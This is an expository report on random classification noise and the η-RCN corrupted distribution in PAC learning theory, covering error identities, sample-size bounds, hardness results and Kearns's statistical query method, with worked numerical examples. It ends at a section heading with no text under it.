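# Random Classification Noise and the η-RCN Corrupted Distribution

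## What is random classification noise, and what is the η-RCN corrupted distribution?

Random classification noise (RCN) is a model of labelling mistakes in machine learning. Each training example has one of two labels. Before the learner receives the examples, RCN independently switches each label to the opposite one with probability η and leaves the rest of the example unchanged. This probability, called the noise rate, is below 1/2 and is the same for every example. If D is the distribution of the examples before the switches, the η-RCN corrupted distribution, D̄_η, is their distribution afterwards. The learner sees only draws from D̄_η but is judged on how well it predicts labels drawn from D.

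### Binary classification and the PAC goal

Binary classification is the task of learning to sort things into two classes. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, illustrates it with a small child and a picture book. An adult tells the child whether each picture shows a dog, and after enough pictures the child can recognise dogs in pictures nobody has named. The picture is the input x, the adult's answer is the label y (+1 for dog, −1 for anything else), and the pair (x, y) is an example.

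Examples come from a distribution D, unknown to the learner, which gives every pair of input and label a probability. We can split D into how often each input occurs and the probability p(x) that an input x has the label +1. If every input has one correct label, p(x) is always 0 or 1, but it lies between them when the input does not determine the label, as with a blurred picture.

A classifier h assigns a label to every input, and its error on D is the probability that h(x) differs from y on a fresh draw (x, y) from D. The Bayes classifier, which outputs +1 where p(x) exceeds 1/2 and −1 elsewhere, has the lowest possible error. Its error is zero if each input always has the same label, and positive otherwise.

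A learner with a finite sample can seldom find the best classifier exactly. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a weaker standard, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which requires the learner to return a classifier with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Neither ε nor δ can be zero, because the learner may never see some rare kind of input and may draw a very unrepresentative sample. In Valiant's basic version, the labels follow a fixed rule from a class the learner knows, while the inputs can have any distribution. An algorithm is efficient if the number of examples and the running time it needs grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

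One class of rules matters more than any other here. A halfspace, or linear classifier, takes an input with d numerical features, forms a weighted sum w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and answers with its sign. In two dimensions the boundary between the two answers is a straight line through the origin, and a constant added to the sum lets the line sit elsewhere. Some distributions leave room to spare around such a boundary. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, call D linearly separable with margin γ > 0 if some weight vector w satisfies

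y(w·x) / (|w₁| + … + |w_d|) ≥ γ

with probability 1 over draws from D. The numerator is positive exactly when the classifier gets the example right. The division is there because doubling all the weights would otherwise double the margin without moving the boundary. With w = (3, 1), for instance, the input (0.5, 0.1) with label +1 has a weighted sum of 1.6 and a normalised margin of 1.6/4 = 0.4. If someone flips its label, the point stays where it is and the margin becomes −0.4.

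### The flipping procedure and two equivalent descriptions

Long and Servedio define the η-RCN corrupted version of D by saying how to draw from it. Spelled out, the procedure is:

1. Draw a pair (x, y) from D.
2. Toss a coin that lands heads with probability η.
3. On heads, hand the learner (x, −y). On tails, hand it (x, y).

Each example's label is flipped independently with probability η. In a sample of 1,000 at η = 0.2, the number of wrong labels therefore varies around 200, with a standard deviation of about 13, and nothing in the sample identifies them. If the same input appears twice, it may have a different label each time. For any η above zero, every input that D can produce can appear with either label under D̄_η, so no classifier fits D̄_η perfectly, even if D was linearly separable with a large margin.

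A classifier's clean error is its error on D, and its noisy error is its error on D̄_η. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, stresses that the learner trains on noisy examples while the PAC criterion concerns clean ones. If the adult with the picture book misnames one picture in five, the child still has to learn to recognise dogs, not to predict what the adult will say next.

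The same distribution can also be written as a mixture. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) has it in the form (1 − η)D + ηD′, where D′ is D with every label reversed. A small rearrangement makes this more telling. Let U be the distribution that takes its inputs from D and its labels from a fair coin. Then U is half D and half D′, so D′ = 2U − D, and substituting gives

D̄_η = (1 − 2η)D + 2ηU.

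With probability 1 − 2η the learner gets an example with its original label, and with probability 2η it gets one whose label is a fair coin toss, independent of the input. At η = 0.2, 40% of the labels are coin tosses. Half of those match the original label, so 20% of all labels are wrong.

*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) extends this second picture to C classes. With probability q (written p in the paper), the label is drawn uniformly from all C classes. The noise rate is then η = (C − 1)q/C, which is q/2 for two classes. In practice, q and η are easy to confuse. Replacing 40% of binary labels with random ones gives η = 0.2, while flipping 40% of them gives η = 0.4.

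A third description works input by input. The learner sees the label +1 on x either because the label was +1 and stayed, or because it was −1 and switched. The probability of seeing +1 is therefore

p̄(x) = (1 − η)p(x) + η(1 − p(x)) = (1 − 2η)p(x) + η.

van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, set out this formula together with the fact that the inputs keep their original frequencies. Those two facts determine D̄_η completely. The formula squeezes the range from 0 to 1 into the narrower range from η to 1 − η, and the midpoint stays put, as subtracting 1/2 from both sides shows:

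p̄(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2η)(p(x) − 1/2).

Because 1 − 2η is positive, p̄(x) is above 1/2 exactly when p(x) is. Therefore, the best possible classifier for D̄_η is also the best possible classifier for D.

The best classifier stays the same under this noise because the two labels flip at equal rates. Its threshold on p(x) is 1/2 whether η is 0.01 or 0.49. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues allow positive labels to flip at rate ρ₊ and negative ones at rate ρ₋. They show that the best classifier for the noisy labels compares p(x) with (1/2 − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), which is exactly 1/2 when the rates are equal. If 40% of the positive labels flip and no negative ones do, the threshold becomes 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and an input with p(x) = 0.7 is classified as negative even though its clean label is more likely to be positive.

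The result compares all possible classifiers and assumes full knowledge of D̄_η. It does not establish how many noisy examples a learner needs to get close to the best classifier. It also does not cover algorithms that search only among halfspaces and minimise a convenient substitute for the error, as much practical training does.

### A small example by hand

Suppose half of all pictures are clear photographs of dogs, 30% are clear photographs of cats, and 20% are blurred shapes, each with a 70% chance of being a dog. With η = 0.2, the shrinkage factor 1 − 2η is 0.6, and the label probability p(x) becomes 0.6p(x) + 0.2.

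| Input | Frequency | p(x) | (x, +1) in D | (x, −1) in D | p̄(x) | (x, +1) in D̄_η | (x, −1) in D̄_η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| Clear cat | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.240 |
| Blurred shape | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.124 | 0.076 |

The mixture formula gives the same entries. For a clear dog with the label −1, D contributes 0.6 × 0 and the fair-coin part contributes 0.4 × 0.25, for a total of 0.100.

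The best answers are dog, not dog, dog on both sides of the table. That classifier has a clean error of 0.06, all from blurred shapes, and a noisy error of 0.100 + 0.060 + 0.076 = 0.236. For the blurred shape, the flips reduce the majority label's lead over an even split from 0.20 in D to 0.12 in D̄_η, so a learner that works from a sample needs more examples of that shape before the majority label is reliable.

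### Why the noise rate stays below one half

At η = 1/2 the factor 1 − 2η is zero, so the genuine part of the mixture vanishes and p̄(x) equals 1/2 for every input. D̄_η is then the same whatever rule produced the original labels, and no amount of data can reveal that rule. Above 1/2, the majority label on each input is the wrong one, and a learner that knew this could reverse every label and face a noise rate of 1 − η instead. The learner generally doesn't know it, so theorists assume η < 1/2. As η approaches 1/2 from below, learning remains possible but takes more data and computation, and the usual definition of an efficient algorithm lets the running time grow polynomially in 1/(1 − 2η) as well.

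*Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) includes the limiting case η = 1/2 and measures error against the noisy labels. Learning is then trivial, because every classifier is wrong half the time and so all are equally good. Certifying the result is harder. The paper studies an algorithm that must accept such data and, whenever it accepts any data set, must guarantee that its halfspace is close to the best available. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, this takes more than polynomial time when the inputs are Gaussian, because no efficient algorithm can distinguish some data sets that a halfspace fits better than chance from data with random labels.

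The factor 1 − 2η also governs what happens when labels pass through noise more than once. Suppose a careless annotator flips labels at rate η₁ and an experimenter then flips the result at rate η₂. A final label is wrong if exactly one of the two flips occurred, which has probability η₁ + η₂ − 2η₁η₂. Calling this η, a line of algebra gives

1 − 2η = (1 − 2η₁)(1 − 2η₂).

Applying RCN at rate 0.2 and then at rate 0.1 gives a combined rate of 0.26, a little less than their sum, because some labels flip twice and return to their original values. With labels written as ±1, each round of noise multiplies y by an independent random sign that is +1 with probability 1 − η and −1 with probability η. The average of that sign is 1 − 2η, and the average of a product of independent signs is the product of their averages. Five rounds at η = 0.1 therefore give a factor of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, which is equivalent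 to a single round at about 0.34. Further rounds push the rate towards 1/2 without reaching it. An experimenter can therefore raise the noise rate of a data set to any higher value below 1/2, and the result is still RCN relative to the original D.

### The Classification Noise Process of 1988

Angluin and Laird introduced the model in *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988) and named it the Classification Noise Process. They started from a weakness in the simplest PAC algorithm, which collects enough examples and returns any rule that agrees with all of them. A single wrong label can mean that no such rule exists. Valiant had already studied errors chosen by an adversary, where learning is possible only if the error rate is very low. Angluin and Laird studied random errors and found that learning remains possible at any rate below one half.

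In the running example, a customs official has to learn to recognise smugglers on sight. During training, inspectors search every traveller thoroughly, so the official sees each traveller's visible attributes, such as hairstyle and nervousness, along with the verdict of the search. The customs service might accept a final rule that classifies 80% of travellers correctly (ε = 0.2) and want 98% confidence that one training period will produce such a rule (δ = 0.02). Noise enters when a search misses contraband, or when an innocent traveller is caught with contraband that someone else hid in their luggage. These mistakes have different causes, but the model gives both the same probability η, independently for each traveller.

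Angluin and Laird wrote that this noise model suits a situation in which a reliable mechanism selects the examples and a separate, unreliable one classifies them. It does not suit a noisy transmission line with independent errors in every bit. Such a line garbles the input as well as the label, so the learner receives inputs from a different distribution, and even a good result would be good for that distribution instead of the true one. Their own algorithm for a class of logical formulas built from short clauses also relies on intact inputs. It estimates how often each clause is false without using the labels, so label noise cannot affect the estimate.

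### Names and notation

The phrase "η-RCN corrupted" and the symbol D̄_η follow Long and Servedio's 2021 note. van Rooyen and colleagues call the same thing symmetric label noise (SLN), a name common in applied work. For example, *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses it for flips with a fixed probability in problems with any number of classes. Another name is "uniform label noise". Diochnos classifies RCN as "noisy completely at random" (NCAR) because the flips depend on neither the input nor the true label. That term is modelled on Donald Rubin's categories for missing data.

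Terminology and notation vary between papers. Natarajan and colleagues use "random classification noise" for a broader model in which each class can have its own flip rate. Several papers, including *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018), write η(x) for the label probability, called p(x) here, and use ρ, σ or δ for the noise rate.

### A wider definition than the original

Angluin and Laird assumed that a true rule fits every clean label. In this report's notation, p(x) is always 0 or 1, and after the flips p̄(x) is always η or 1 − η. All the uncertainty in the labels therefore comes from the noise, and the true rule disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of exactly η.

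The flipping procedure does not need this assumption. Van Rooyen and colleagues apply it to an arbitrary distribution over inputs and labels, including distributions like the one in the table, where some inputs can have either label even before flipping. The formulas for the mixture and for p̄(x) still hold, as does the argument about the best classifier. However, a perfect classifier for D is no longer guaranteed to exist, so the PAC goal becomes a clean error within ε of the lowest achievable in the chosen class.

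In the 1988 setting the noise rate leaves a visible trace in the data, but in the general setting it need not. The last two columns of the table, taken alone, could result from η = 0.2 acting on the D shown there, from η = 0.1 acting on a distribution whose three label probabilities are 0.875, 0.125 and 0.65, or from no noise at all, if even clear photographs are ambiguous under the clean distribution. The observed labels only give an upper bound on η. Since p̄(x) always lies between η and 1 − η, an input that shows the label +1 80% of the time rules out any η above 0.2. Narrowing η further requires an assumption about the clean distribution.

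## How does label flipping change error rates and the number of examples needed?

### The error identity

Take a classifier h whose clean error is e. On a draw from D̄_η, h can disagree with the label in two ways. Either h is wrong about the original label and the label stays as it was, which has probability (1 − η)e, or h is right and the label flips, which has probability η(1 − e). We can multiply the probabilities because the coin that decides the flip is independent of the input and the label, and therefore of whether h was right. Adding the two cases gives

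noisy error = (1 − η)e + η(1 − e) = η + (1 − 2η) × clean error.

We can check the identity on the picture example from the previous section. With η = 0.2, the best classifier has a clean error of 0.06, so its noisy error is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.236, which matches the table. A classifier that answers "not dog" for blurred shapes has a clean error of 0.14 and a noisy error of 0.284. The noise therefore multiplies the gap between the two classifiers by 0.6, from 0.08 to 0.048.

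For any two classifiers g and h, subtracting one identity from the other removes the constant η:

noisy error of h − noisy error of g = (1 − 2η)(clean error of h − clean error of g).

Since 1 − 2η is positive, whichever of two classifiers has the lower error on D also has the lower error on D̄_η. The noise therefore preserves the whole ranking of classifiers, which is a stronger result than the earlier one about the Bayes classifier. For example, if a learner can choose only among halfspaces and they all fit D badly, the best one on D is still the best on D̄_η. Diochnos stresses that the argument never assumes a perfect classifier exists.

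Label flipping preserves the ranking of classifiers by error rate but shrinks the differences between them. At η = 0.4, a perfect classifier has a noisy error of 40% and random guessing has 50%, so a classifier that scores 41% on noisy test data has a clean error of only 5%. To bring its clean error within ε of the best, a learner has to bring its noisy error within (1 − 2η)ε of the best. *Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* therefore treats the two goals as equivalent up to a rescaling of ε.

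The ranking of rules by error rate can change if the flip rate depends on the input. Angluin and Laird give an example with two inputs, a and b, which occur 10% and 90% of the time. The true rule labels both positive, and labels flip at rate 0.6 on a and 0.48 on b. The true rule then disagrees with the noisy labels 49.2% of the time, while the rule that labels only b positive disagrees 47.2% of the time. A learner that chose the rule with the lower disagreement rate would choose the wrong one, even though fewer than half of all labels are wrong.

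### How many examples are enough without noise

The identity concerns exact probabilities, and a learner has only a sample. To see what the flips cost, it helps to start with clean labels. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite class H, and some classifier h\* in H fits every clean label. A classifier with error above ε agrees with m clean examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are fewer than |H| such classifiers, so the probability that any of them agrees with the whole sample is below |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives

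m = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ).

With this many examples, any classifier that makes no mistakes on the sample is good enough.

For example, suppose each input has 20 yes-or-no features, and each classifier outputs +1 exactly when every feature in some fixed subset is present. These classifiers are called monotone conjunctions, and there are 2²⁰ of them, a little over a million. For ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 337 examples.

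### The Angluin–Laird theorem

Since noise can leave no classifier that agrees with the whole sample, Angluin and Laird replaced "no disagreements" with "fewest disagreements", a rule now known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Their theorem covers a finite class H that contains a perfect classifier h\* for the clean labels, and a learner that knows some upper bound η_b on the noise rate, with η ≤ η_b < 1/2. If

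m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η_b)²),

then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier with the fewest disagreements has a clean error below ε. George Shackelford and Dennis Volper found the same theorem independently.

The proof starts from the identity, which implies that the perfect classifier h\* has a noisy error of exactly η. A bad classifier, meaning one with a clean error of at least ε, has a noisy error of at least η + ε(1 − 2η). The noisy error of every bad classifier therefore exceeds that of h\* by at least ε(1 − 2η).

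Suppose that every classifier's disagreement rate on the sample differs from its noisy error by less than half of that gap, ε(1 − 2η)/2. Then the disagreement rate of h\* is below the midpoint η + ε(1 − 2η)/2, and that of every bad classifier is above it. ERM therefore returns either h\* or another classifier that isn't bad.

It remains to find how large a sample makes all the rates this accurate. Hoeffding's inequality states that the average of m independent quantities between 0 and 1 misses its expected value by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−2mt²). Disagreements are such quantities (1 for a disagreement, 0 otherwise), and putting t = ε(1 − 2η)/2 gives, for any one classifier,

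probability of a miss ≤ 2 exp(−mε²(1 − 2η)²/2).

The learner needs accurate estimates for all |H| classifiers at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one estimate is inaccurate is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, so it suffices to make each probability at most δ/|H|. Solving for m gives the theorem's formula with η in place of η_b. Since η_b is at least η, using η_b can only increase m, so the guarantee still holds. The learner needs η_b only to decide how much data to collect, because counting disagreements doesn't involve the noise rate.

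For the class of 2²⁰ conjunctions with ε = δ = 0.05, the theorem's sample size is about 21,900 examples at η_b = 0.1 and 351,000 at η_b = 0.4. If the true noise rate is 0.4, h\* disagrees with 40% of the labels and a classifier with error of at least ε disagrees with at least 41%, so the sample must be large enough to estimate about a million disagreement rates to within half a percentage point.

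The size of the class matters much less, because the number of examples needed depends on its logarithm. Going from 20 features to 40 squares the number of classifiers, but at η_b = 0.1 it raises the number of examples needed only from 21,900 to 39,300. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 adds about 5,800 examples.

The proof needs only small changes when no classifier in H is perfect. The best classifier in H replaces h\*, and "bad" now means having clean error at least ε above the best. The gap in noisy error is still at least ε(1 − 2η), so the same sample size brings the clean error within ε of the lowest in H.

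### How much of the cost comes from the noise

In the increase from 337 examples to 351,000, the noise term accounts for only a factor of 25, which is 1/(1 − 2η_b)² when 40% of the labels are flipped. The other factor, about 42, comes from the method of proof, which has ε² where the noise-free argument has ε. Even with η_b = 0, the theorem's formula gives about 14,000 examples.

Estimating each classifier's disagreement rate separately uses more examples than necessary. If h and h\* give the same answer on an input, a flipped label there counts against both, so it doesn't change which has the lower disagreement rate. Only inputs on which they differ affect the comparison, and if h has clean error ε, they make up a fraction ε of the data.

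A direct comparison uses this. Let r be the clean error of h. Each example leaves the contest unchanged with probability 1 − r, counts in favour of h\* with probability r(1 − η), and counts in favour of h with probability rη. A standard exponential-moment (Chernoff) argument shows that h ties or beats h\* on m examples with probability at most

[1 − r(1 − 2√(η(1 − η)))]^m.

Applying the union bound to the bad classifiers, as before, gives a sufficient sample size of

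m = ln(|H|/δ) / (ε(1 − 2√(η_b(1 − η_b)))).

When η_b = 0, this is the noise-free formula. The expression 1 − 2√(η(1 − η)) lies between (1 − 2η)²/2 and (1 − 2η)², so the dependence on the noise rate is the same as before, up to a factor of two, but ε replaces ε².

| η_b | Theorem with ε² | Direct comparison with ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14,000 | 337 |
| 0.1 | 21,900 | 843 |
| 0.2 | 39,000 | 1,690 |
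| 0.4 | 351,000 | 16,700 |
| 0.45 | 1,404,000 | 67,300 |

On this sharper accounting, noise at 0.1 multiplies the sufficient sample by 2.5, and noise at 0.4 multiplies it by about 50.

Laird had already obtained a bound that grows as 1/ε in his 1987 doctoral work, as Angluin and Laird mention after their proof. For infinite classes such as halfspaces, ln|H| is infinite, so theorists instead use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension V, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have V = 3, because some line produces each of the eight labellings of a triangle's corners, but no set of four points allows all sixteen. Laird showed that, if computing time is unlimited, the classes learnable from noisy labels are exactly those with finite V, the same ones as without noise. Cesa-Bianchi, Fischer and colleagues then proved in *Randomized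 Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* (1997) that ERM succeeds with about V/(ε(1 − 2η)²) examples, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

The improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε depends on the setting. *Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption* (2022) summarises the general result, which is due to Pascal Massart and Élodie Nédélec. With m examples, the excess error shrinks like 1/√m in the worst case, but it can shrink almost like 1/m if the label probabilities stay a fixed distance from 1/2. RCN applied to a perfect rule meets that condition, since every input has a noisy label probability of η or 1 − η. If the clean labels are themselves ambiguous, some label probabilities may be very close to 1/2, and the slower rate can be unavoidable. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (Arunachalam and de Wolf, 2016) gives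 the two standard rates. Learning takes on the order of (V + ln(1/δ))/ε examples when a perfect classifier exists and the labels are clean, and (V + ln(1/δ))/ε² when the labels can follow any distribution.

### Why no method can do much better

A cleverer algorithm than ERM might conceivably get by on far fewer noisy examples. Lower bounds rule this out. Hans Ulrich Simon proved the main one as part of a more general study, *General Bounds on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning Probabilistic Concepts*, in which every input has its own probability of a positive label. Javed Aslam and Scott Decatur added the part that depends on δ. Together they show that a learner which must cope with every input distribution needs at least a constant times

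(V + ln(1/δ)) / (ε(1 − 2η)²)

examples. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues used Simon's result to conclude that their own bound for ERM leaves little room for improvement.

An information argument helps explain the formula. In the noise-free version that Arunachalam and de Wolf describe, one very common input has probability 1 − 4ε, and V rare inputs share the remaining 4ε. The class can label the rare inputs in every possible way, so the label of one gives no information about the others. To reach error ε, the learner must get at least three quarters of the rare labels right, which takes on the order of V bits of information. Only a fraction 4ε of the examples involve a rare input, so the learner needs on the order of V/ε examples.

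A clean label on a rare input gives one bit of information, but a label flipped with probability η gives only 1 − H(η) bits, where H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η) is the entropy of the flip. This is 0.53 bits at η = 0.1 and 0.029 bits at η = 0.4. Near η = 1/2 it is about 0.72(1 − 2η)², so the square of the shrinkage factor appears here too. Arunachalam and de Wolf proved the same lower bound for a learner that receives its noisy examples as quantum states, so even this richer data doesn't remove the need for more examples.

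For some classes, noise increases the required sample by slightly more than the factor 1/(1−2η)². Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, studied a learner that has to locate several short positive intervals on a line. They divided the line into blocks and hid one interval in each, at one of about 1/(4ε) possible positions. Without noise, positive labels are rare, and a single one reveals the position of an interval. At a fixed noise rate, most positive labels are flipped negatives, so each gives the learner very little information. As ε shrinks, the required sample grows like (V/ε) ln(1/ε), whereas their bound for clean labels grows only like V/ε. The extra logarithm also applies to halfspaces and axis-parallel rectangles. Gentile and Helmbold found that this logarithm is the best possible, since Laird's analysis gives a matching upper bound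 for a learner that knows the distribution of the inputs.

### Finding a bound on an unknown noise rate

All the sufficient sample sizes above depend on η_b, and someone who collects labels from strangers may not know how to set it. Angluin and Laird showed how to find a suitable value from the noisy data, assuming only that η is below 1/2. This is possible because, by the identity, h\* has the smallest noisy error in the class, and that error equals η.

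The difficulty is that η_b has to fit between η and 1/2, and the learner doesn't know how narrow that space is. Their algorithm therefore tries 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, halving the distance to 1/2 each time. In round r, with the guess η_b = 1/2 − 2^−(r+1), it works as follows, in Diochnos's slightly streamlined version:

1. Draw at least 2^(2r+3) ln(2^(r+1)|H|/δ) new noisy examples.
2. Find the smallest disagreement rate of any classifier in H.
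3. If that rate is below η_b − 2^−(r+2), stop and return η_b. Otherwise move on to the next guess.

The sample in round r is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2^r, every disagreement rate is within 2^−(r+2) of the corresponding noisy error. The failure probabilities add up to at most δ over all rounds. When the estimates are accurate, the algorithm cannot stop at a guess below η, because every noisy error is at least η and so every observed rate is above η − 2^−(r+2), which is higher than the stopping threshold. The algorithm must stop once the guess exceeds η by 2^−(r+1), because the observed rate of h\* is then below the threshold. This happens by round 1 + ⌈log₂(1/(1 − 2η))⌉.

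Suppose η = 0.3, with the same million conjunctions and δ = 0.05. The first guess, 0.25, uses 584 examples and fails because the smallest rate is not below the threshold of 0.125. The second guess, 0.375, uses 2,425 examples, and its threshold of 0.3125 is so close to 0.3 that the guess could pass or fail. The third guess, 0.4375, uses 10,052 examples and passes because the rate for h\* is well below the threshold of about 0.406. The search takes at most about 13,100 examples in total.

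The search may return a value η_b well above η, which increases the number of examples needed. With η_b = 0.4375, the ε² theorem gives about 899,000 examples, compared with 88,000 for the true rate of 0.3. Diochnos proves that when the search succeeds, 1 − 2η_b is at least a quarter of 1 − 2η, so the sample size in the theorem grows by a factor of at most 16.

This guarantee depends on H containing a classifier that fits the clean labels. Otherwise, the smallest noisy error is η plus (1 − 2η) times the lowest clean error in the class, and we cannot tell from the noisy data how much each term contributes. The returned value is still a valid upper bound on η as long as the estimates are accurate, because no classifier's noisy error can fall below η, but it may be far too high. For example, if there is no noise and the best classifier in H gets 45% of the clean labels wrong, the algorithm rejects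 1/4, 3/8 and 7/16 and returns a value even closer to 1/2, although the true η is 0. If the clean labels are coin tosses, the smallest noisy error is 1/2 and the search may never end.

### The obstacle: finding the classifier with the fewest disagreements

Both the theorem and the search for η_b rely on finding the classifier that disagrees least with the sample, but neither provides a method for finding it. With 20 features, a computer can check all of the roughly one million conjunctions. With 100 features, the theorem's sample size is a manageable 91,000 examples at η_b = 0.1, but there are about 10³⁰ conjunctions to check.

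For some classes, a learner can find the function that disagrees with the fewest labels in the data without checking every function. Diochnos gives the example of symmetric functions, whose output depends only on how many of the n features are present. There are 2^(n+1) of them, but the learner needs only one pass through the data. For each count from 0 to n, it picks the majority label among the examples with that count.

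Angluin and Laird proved that it is NP-complete to decide, given a labelled sample and a number k, whether some monotone conjunction disagrees with at most k of the examples. A polynomial-time method for this problem is therefore unlikely to exist. It would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP, including thousands of scheduling, routing and packing problems for which nobody knows one.

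The proof translates a known NP-complete problem, vertex cover, into a sample. A vertex cover of a network is a set of points that includes at least one end of every link, and the problem is to decide whether a cover with at most k points exists. For a network with n points, the sample has n features, one for each point. Each point gives one positive example, in which that point's feature is absent and all the others are present. Each link gives n + 1 copies of a negative example, in which the features of its two ends are absent and all the others are present.

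On this sample, a conjunction wrongly rejects one positive example for every feature it includes. It correctly rejects a link's negative examples only if it includes at least one of the link's ends. Otherwise, that link adds n + 1 disagreements, which is more than the total from including every feature. The best conjunction therefore includes the points of a smallest vertex cover, and its number of disagreements is the size of that cover. In a triangle, for example, including two of the three points produces two disagreements, while including only one produces five, one from the positive example and four from the copies of the uncovered link.

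This result applies only to exactly minimising disagreements on arbitrary samples. It does not show that monotone conjunctions are hard to learn under RCN, where a true rule labels the examples and each label is then flipped independently with a fixed probability. Angluin and Laird's algorithm for formulas built from short clauses learns these conjunctions in polynomial time, because it examines clauses one at a time instead of comparing whole formulas. The formula it returns may not have the fewest disagreements with the sample, but with high probability its clean error is below ε.

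That algorithm was built for one family of formulas. Aslam (1995) observed in *Noise Tolerant Algorithms for Learning and Searching* that the general method of minimising disagreements is not computationally efficient in most cases. Kearns introduced the first general framework for efficient learning under RCN in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*. It applies to algorithms that use estimated averages over the data instead of individual examples.

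## How can a learning algorithm be made to tolerate flipped labels?

### How one wrong label ruins a learner

Many of the earliest PAC algorithms work by elimination. To learn a monotone conjunction from clean labels, a learner can start with the rule that requires all n features and remove every feature that any positive example lacks. This never removes a feature that the true rule requires, because every positive example has it. An unneeded feature stays only if positive examples rarely lack it, so keeping it causes few errors.

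Suppose that 1% of inputs have none of the features. Their true label is negative, but at η = 0.2 one in five of them is labeled positive. A single such example makes the learner strike out every feature, which leaves a rule that accepts everything. A sample of 337 examples, which was enough for 20 features with clean labels, contains at least one such example about 49% of the time. With ten times as many examples, the figure is 99.9%, so extra data makes the learner worse. Kearns and Umesh Vazirani use a similar case in their textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise*. Flipped labels also break their rectangle learner, which looks for the smallest rectangle that contains every positive example and no negative one.

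### Counting instead of eliminating

Angluin and Laird avoided this in their algorithm for k-CNF formulas, which join short clauses with "and". Each clause joins at most k features or negated features with "or". For example, (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₃ or x₄ or x₅) is a k-CNF formula with k = 3. With n features there are at most (2n + 1)^k possible clauses, or 9,261 for ten features and k = 3, which is few enough for the learner to examine every one.

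Take a clause that belongs to the true formula. Whenever it is false, the whole formula is false, so the true label is negative and a positive label can only come from a flip. Among the inputs that make the clause false, the fraction with a positive label is therefore η. For any other clause, let r be the fraction of those inputs whose true label is positive. The fraction with a positive observed label is then

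η + (1 − 2η)r.

At η = 0.2, a clause with r = 0.5 has positive labels on 50% of the inputs that make it false, compared with 20% for a clause in the true formula. The algorithm estimates this fraction for each clause, and a single wrong label hardly changes the estimate. It then drops the clauses whose estimates are clearly above η.

If a clause is almost never false, the sample has too few inputs that make it false for a good estimate, but including or omitting the clause then barely affects the error. The algorithm also has to estimate η. If some clause of the true formula is false reasonably often, the smallest fraction found for any clause is close to η. Otherwise, the true formula is nearly always satisfied, so almost all negative labels are flips and their overall share is close to η. Neither quantity can be much below η in a large sample, so the algorithm uses the smaller of the two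 as its estimate.

### Learning from statistical queries

Kearns turned this approach into a general model. A statistical query (SQ) consists of a 0/1-valued function φ(x, y) and a tolerance τ. The answer is a number within τ of the probability that φ(x, y) = 1 under the clean distribution D. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* gives "the first two bits are equal and the label is positive" as an example of a property to query. The learner receives only these approximate probabilities, never labelled examples, and it must succeed for any errors within the tolerance.

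An efficient SQ algorithm makes at most polynomially many queries, each with a φ that can be evaluated in polynomial time, and its 1/τ grows at most polynomially. The limit on 1/τ matters because very precise answers could reveal individual examples. The elimination learner effectively tests whether the probability of a positive example without a given feature is exactly zero, but a query with a tolerance within this limit can establish only that the probability is small. Kearns points out that a related algorithm by David Haussler almost fits the SQ model but implicitly requires too much precision.

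The learner may still draw inputs without labels, since RCN doesn't change them. It can also estimate a conditional probability as the ratio of two query answers, provided the condition isn't too rare. The definition omits the PAC model's δ because query answers always lie within the tolerance, but δ is needed again when the answers are estimated from a real sample.

### Kearns's theorem and its proof

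Kearns proved that any class of rules with an efficient SQ algorithm is efficiently PAC learnable under RCN at every noise rate below 1/2. The proof shows how to answer each query about D using only examples from D̄_η.

Chan (2021), in *Random Classification Noise model*, gives a short version. Since y is either +1 or −1, any query function splits into a part that ignores the label and a part proportional to it:

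φ(x, y) = f(x) + g(x)y,

where f(x) = (φ(x, 1) + φ(x, −1))/2 and g(x) = (φ(x, 1) − φ(x, −1))/2. Substituting y = 1 and y = −1 confirms this.

The noise does not change the average of f(x), because it does not change the inputs. For g(x)y, the label keeps its sign with probability 1 − η and reverses it with probability η, so

noisy average of g(x)y = (1 − η) × clean average − η × clean average = (1 − 2η) × clean average.

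Dividing by 1 − 2η undoes the shrinkage:

clean average of φ = average of f(x) + (noisy average of g(x)y)/(1 − 2η).

The learner can estimate both averages on the right from a sample from D̄_η, so it gets its answers about clean labels without identifying which labels are wrong. The argument also works if the clean labels are themselves uncertain, since it doesn't depend on a true rule having produced them.

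Kearns's original proof separates the inputs where changing the label would change φ from those where it would not. Because g(x) is zero on the second group, the two proofs make the same correction.

### How many noisy examples the queries need

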